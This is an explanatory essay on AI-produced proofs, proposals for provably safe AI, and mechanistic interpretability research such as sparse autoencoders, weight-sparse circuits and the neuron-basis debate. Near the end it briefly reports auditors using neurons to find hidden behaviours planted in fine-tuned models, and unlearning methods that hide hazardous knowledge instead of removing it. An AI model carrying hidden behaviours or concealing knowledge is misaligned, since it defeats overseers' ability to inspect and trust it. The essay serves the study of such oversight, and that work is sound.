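Proofs are the extreme case of text that a machine can check. In December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller closed part of the space within itself. Claude constructed a rule that doesn't. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before.

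*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof and ran three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also compared the formal statement with the original question. When the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the claim false, Lean rejected the proof.

Other recent proofs differ greatly in how well people understand them, and length isn't the reason.

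| Result | Lines of Lean | What people can read instead |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspace problem | 3,753 | A paper, and a walkthrough by the mathematician Cătălin Badea |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | The 1995 proof by Andrew Wiles |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million | An outline of the argument |

Claude's version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long to read, but Anthropic says it follows the argument of Wiles and Richard Taylor, which number theorists already knew. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That proof doesn't follow an argument mathematicians already knew. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical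 library have "full confidence" that it is correct. Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, said that he had "no understanding of the proof, and nobody does" (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026), but he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered.

As with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, mathematicians can be certain that a result is true without understanding why. The mathematician Terence Tao now tracks both certainty and understanding. His *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists new results by how "digested" they are, starting with a human-readable proof about fluid flow.

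STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of this gap. *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reasons. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. Authors who do this can't answer basic questions after a talk, and the committee sees little point in a conference of such talks. It was also worried about the number of submissions. The two previous conferences drew about 800 each, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027.

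Each STOC paper now needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The committee says it mainly evaluates the paper, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so a correct proof may not be enough if its authors can't explain it.

### Could proofs make AI safe?

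For some purposes, a checked result might be enough. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only with a mathematical proof that it meets their safety requirements. Special hardware would block any program without one. Finding such a proof may take a superhuman AI, but a small, simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that found it. They also hoped to turn what trained networks have learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify.

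*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general scheme with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

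The usual objection is that most of the difficulty lies in the first two parts. For example, suppose a hospital's specification is that the program must never send home a patient whose risk of dying is above 1%, and its world model comes from the old pneumonia records. In that model, asthma lowers the risk. A verifier could then correctly prove that the program is safe even though it sends asthma patients home. Andrew Dickson argued more generally in a 2024 essay that a proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly.

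Mathematicians sometimes prove the wrong statement, even though their claims are far more precise than "do no harm". According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 computer-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had reviewed the definition of the hypothesis in Lean's library before the proof existed, but no library contains a reviewed definition of harm.

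Supporters can reply that a narrow guarantee is still valuable. "This program never sends patient records outside the hospital's network" is much easier to specify than "this program is good for patients", and proving it would rule out a real danger. The objection is much stronger against using proofs as the main safeguard for an AI that can act almost anywhere, which is what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

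### Code that nobody reads

All of these proposals assume that people can read at least some of what the machines write. Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, expects people to lose this ability. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), he argues that AI systems write tidy code today only because they learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, then trained against themselves and arrived at moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit thinks coding systems will likewise find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly" once developers train them to optimize rather than imitate.

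Programs would then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects", which people would study from the outside as physicists study nature. Trusted AI tools would establish that the programs were correct and safe. Shavit doesn't regard this as a great loss, because comments and clear structure exist mainly for human maintainers, and the AI that wrote a program can always analyze or change it later.

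This prediction depends on what developers reward. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule came out of an optimization process, yet it fits on one line. Developers willing to accept somewhat slower programs could also penalize long or tangled code, as GOSDT penalizes the leaves of a tree. The Riemann proof is better evidence for Shavit. Alpöge joked about making it as long as possible and suspects that most of it is unnecessary, but the checkers accepted it because they test only whether each step is valid.

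Using the AI that wrote the code would help with repairs, but its explanation of the code would also be post hoc. A proof would be better, because it could show that an unreadable program meets a requirement people can read. But someone has to think of the requirement first, and nobody had thought of one about asthma until the pneumonia researchers read a model.

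## Can readable structure be found or built inside a neural network?

Concept bottlenecks and logic programs put a readable part next to a neural network but leave the network itself opaque. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read the network itself. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, compares this to reverse engineering a computer program from its machine code. The network's weights are like the code, and a neuron, or a pattern across several neurons, is like a variable. If the comparison is right, a trained network might contain something like MYCIN's rules in a form that nobody has translated yet.

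### Why neurons looked unreadable

Each neuron computes one of the network's weighted sums and passes it through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is high. To find out what a neuron does, they usually start by collecting the inputs that make it fire most strongly.

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

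The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often confuse the two. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one possible cause of it.

*The Story So Far* gives a simple example of such a code. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". With 1,000 neurons, there are 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons. But concepts can interfere. If neurons 1 and 2 mean "cat" and 3 and 4 mean "lamp", a picture of a cat beside a lamp makes all four fire. The same four would fire if the picture instead showed the concept coded by 1 and 3 beside the one coded by 2 and 4. The code therefore works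 only if few concepts are present at once. A 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread says that superposition can arise naturally in training when the useful concepts are rare in this way.

If networks really use such codes, reading them one neuron at a time is hopeless. Researchers responded with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to break the first network's activations into separate concepts, called features. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. For a list of activations x, a common version of the method minimizes

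‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes using many features at once, as GOSDT's penalty does for the leaves of a tree. In 2023 Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

Features were much easier to read than neurons, but they belong to a second model that only approximates the original network. An explanation built from them, like one from LIME, can be wrong about the network because it may describe the approximation instead.

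### Networks with almost no connections

One way around this is to train a network that is less tangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

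The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuit had to give the right answer a probability of about 86% (a loss of 0.15). The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted Python equally well.

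The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works like this:

1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, one neuron fires whether the mark is single or double.
2. A second neuron has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

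That is about as easy to follow as a MYCIN rule, and it comes from the network's own weights rather than a second model. When the researchers disabled only that circuit, the model did the task much worse.

Reading a circuit also revealed a fault. To decide whether a list contains other lists, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average and that extra brackets in a comment would raise it. Both changes caused the model to make mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had analyzed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group had similarly used a readable model to design an example it would get wrong, an imaginary apartment with too many bathrooms.

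Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If the training cost rises in proportion, a sparse counterpart to a model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

In a sparse model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but worse at predicting. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is better in both respects, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

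A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. To study an existing dense model, Gao's group also trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the wrong mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

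### An equation in place of a network's representations

Ordinary neural networks may already contain something like symbols. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed how they could, and his group has since tested whether they do.

The difficulty for any such proposal is word order. A network represents a sentence as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If it simply added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. Smolensky's solution was to combine each item, called a filler, with a role that marks its position. The version that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested is

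W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it.

Suppose we encode pairs of letters using A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, with (1, 0) for the role "first" and (0, 1) for the role "second". In the pair CA, the C contributes (3, 0) and the A contributes (0, 1), so the total is (3, 1). The pair AC gives (1, 3), so the encoding preserves the order. If W then turns each (x, y) into (2x + y, x − y), CA becomes (7, 2) and AC becomes (5, −2). The letters are no longer recognizable in these numbers, but the structure is intact because the same transformation applies to every pair.

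To test a network, McCoy and colleagues first choose the fillers and roles. They then fit W, b and the vectors so that the equation reproduces the network's representations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace those representations with the equation's output and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

In small networks that reverse lists of letters, an equation that gave each letter a role based on its position from both ends led to the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten runs. An equation that gave every letter the same role did very badly, as expected if the network keeps track of order. The main test was on GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available language model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. The researchers replaced the model's representations of the input at all 25 layers. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic,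 by 2.36 percentage points.

They could also edit one symbol at a time. After the model read −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's vector for the 3 and added the one for an 8 in the same position, which changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" by changing its role, and the model continued as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, an average of 90.3% of edits had the intended effect.

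To check whether the equation had memorized a separate code for every combination of word and position, the researchers fitted it without certain combinations, such as C in third place, and then tested it on those. It did well above chance in nearly all the small networks, and in the language models they tested this way.

This is strong evidence that ordinary networks can hold structured combinations of symbols, and it gives Newell and Simon's hypothesis some unexpected support. But in terms of Olah's comparison, the researchers have decoded only some of the program's data, and most of its code remains undecoded. They say they are not explaining how the network produces its representations, and the equation doesn't describe how GPT-OSS then computes the answer from them.

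People also had to supply the roles, which they could do because everyone knows the positions in a sum or a short sentence. Nobody has a similar list for a face, or for whatever a network uses to judge a pneumonia patient. A successful equation may also include distinctions that the network doesn't make, since McCoy's group looked for any equation that worked rather than the simplest one.

### Attention heads as Python programs

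Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to translate some of the code. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, an attention head assigns weights to other tokens that determine how much information it takes from each. The researchers recorded these weights on simple children's stories. They showed summaries to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for Python functions that would produce the same weights from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real head:

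Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the head's weight on a token and Â is the program's. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on one token and 0.2 on another, while the program puts all its weight on the first. The overlap is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or 67%.

With the best available program for each head, the mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, the largest of these three. Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs, beginning with the heads that matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

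The 16% makes the programs look better than they are, because many heads attend mostly to the first token, contribute little, and are among the easiest to imitate. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. In the other two models, replacing heads did less harm than deleting them throughout, so the programs captured some useful work. Even a perfect program would show only which tokens a head attends to, because the network's own weights still determine what information the head copies from them.

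For 95.8% of GPT-2 heads, the best program was one written for a different head. This probably means that many heads do similar things. The language model's first account of a head was therefore rarely the best one, and the researchers found this out only because they could run the programs and compare them.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders are worth the trouble only if individual neurons are too tangled to interpret. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of ordinary neurons could be as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. The wider argument began in October, when Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

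Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped create the view he now rejects. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and this became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says no later neuron recovers it. He also now explains the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

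He blames many of InceptionV1's unreadable neurons on flaws in its design. The researchers who first studied the network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He finds that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data but later improvements to the design.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases come from neurons that grow new branches during training. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well have called it polysemantic.

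His estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B are far more optimistic than earlier ones. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each sign a "pole" of the neuron.

| Share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

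He calls the new figures preliminary, and they depend on how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and the auditor has to decide whether those responses count as the same function.

### The evidence since October

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, replaces some of these judgments with experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its sub-networks, the "experts", for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

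AI agents then studied individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones that a model had predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

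Even at 95% accuracy, the judge could be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995. The description would still be useful for finding out roughly what the neuron does, but it would be a poor substitute for running the network.

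In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied both what makes neurons fire and how neurons affect a model's output. They found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron could look polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated concepts, if one considered only what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

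They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. This had been an argument against reading single neurons, but the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still make sense of them as a group.

Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether any of this is useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Most of the "unlearning" methods the pair tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, which a developer who looked only at the model's answers might have missed. The neurons helped to show how the knowledge was hidden.

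### The replies

Several researchers thought the reaction to Cammarata's essay went too far. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

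Potts responded before the companion paper appeared, and that paper's experiments answer part of the first complaint. Hilton's figure is harder to assess because there is no agreed way to measure such a share. But it and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. DEC's engineers could read every one of XCON's rules but couldn't predict how the system would behave after they changed one. Someone who knows the main function of most neurons in a model may likewise understand very little of what the neurons do together.

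Older evidence also counts against explaining networks through individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, certain combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than individual neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, predates the improvements in design, but a test on a modern image network would be more convincing than that reply.

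The most informative reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In the four families of dense models, larger models had to keep more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
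|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire left one expert in its model untouched, and that this expert is active on every token. If that expert is counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

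These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but they do affect how useful that claim is. At one minute per neuron, examining the neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take about six working weeks, and the largest model would take more than two years. Explaining one choice, such as why a model wrote "John", may take far fewer neurons than preserving all its predictions, and the circuits that Arora's group traced suggest that it often does.

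### What would a complete description provide?

If researchers had an accurate description of every neuron in a language model, the list would be too long for anyone to read in full, but people could search it, as MYCIN's routines searched for every rule that might identify Neisseria. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has 458,752 neurons, about 76 times as many as the 6,000 rules in the highest estimate for XCON. A hospital could look up the neurons that respond to asthma, see whether they lower the predicted risk, and test the model without them. That would recover much of the ability to find faults before use, at least when people know what to search for.

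The description would not justify the network's predictions. It could show that some neurons lower the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but it could not explain why, because the network does not contain the fact that these patients had received intensive care. MYCIN likewise did not contain the reason for its tetracycline rule.

The labels would also need checking. MYCIN generated the English version of a rule from the code it ran, whereas a neuron's description is a guess based on examples, so Drew McDermott's complaint about flattering names applies to it. Researchers can test a neuron's label, because a wrong one should fail to predict which passages activate the neuron, but two labels can agree on ordinary text and differ elsewhere. People would most need an explanation when a model faces an unfamiliar situation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a 2026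 blog post by testingthewaters, argues that an explanation has to predict what the model does in such situations, and proposes tests on gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to break a model's safeguards.

AI systems can do the reading that people have no time for. The programs for the attention heads in all four models that Hayes's group studied cost about $150 to produce, or nine cents a head. AI agents wrote Goodfire's descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that turns a model's activations directly into English. A doctor could then ask an AI reader whether a network does anything strange with a patient's medical history and get a one-paragraph answer instead of half a million descriptions.

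That paragraph would be another post hoc explanation, but it would be easier to check than a model's written account of its own reasoning, because each claim would refer to particular neurons. If it includes the claim that neuron 2,760 lowers the predicted risk for asthma patients, an engineer can switch the neuron off and see whether the prediction changes. Omissions are much harder to catch. If the paragraph doesn't mention asthma, the engineer has no claim to test, and a reader trained on similar data might omit the asthma pattern because it is also normal in that data.

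Some of what a network does may also have no short summary. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, and they accept that capable models may perform some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". An AI reader could work through such a circuit much faster than a person, but its summary would have to leave out most of the circuit, just as a chess teacher explaining an endgame table would have to leave out most of the table.
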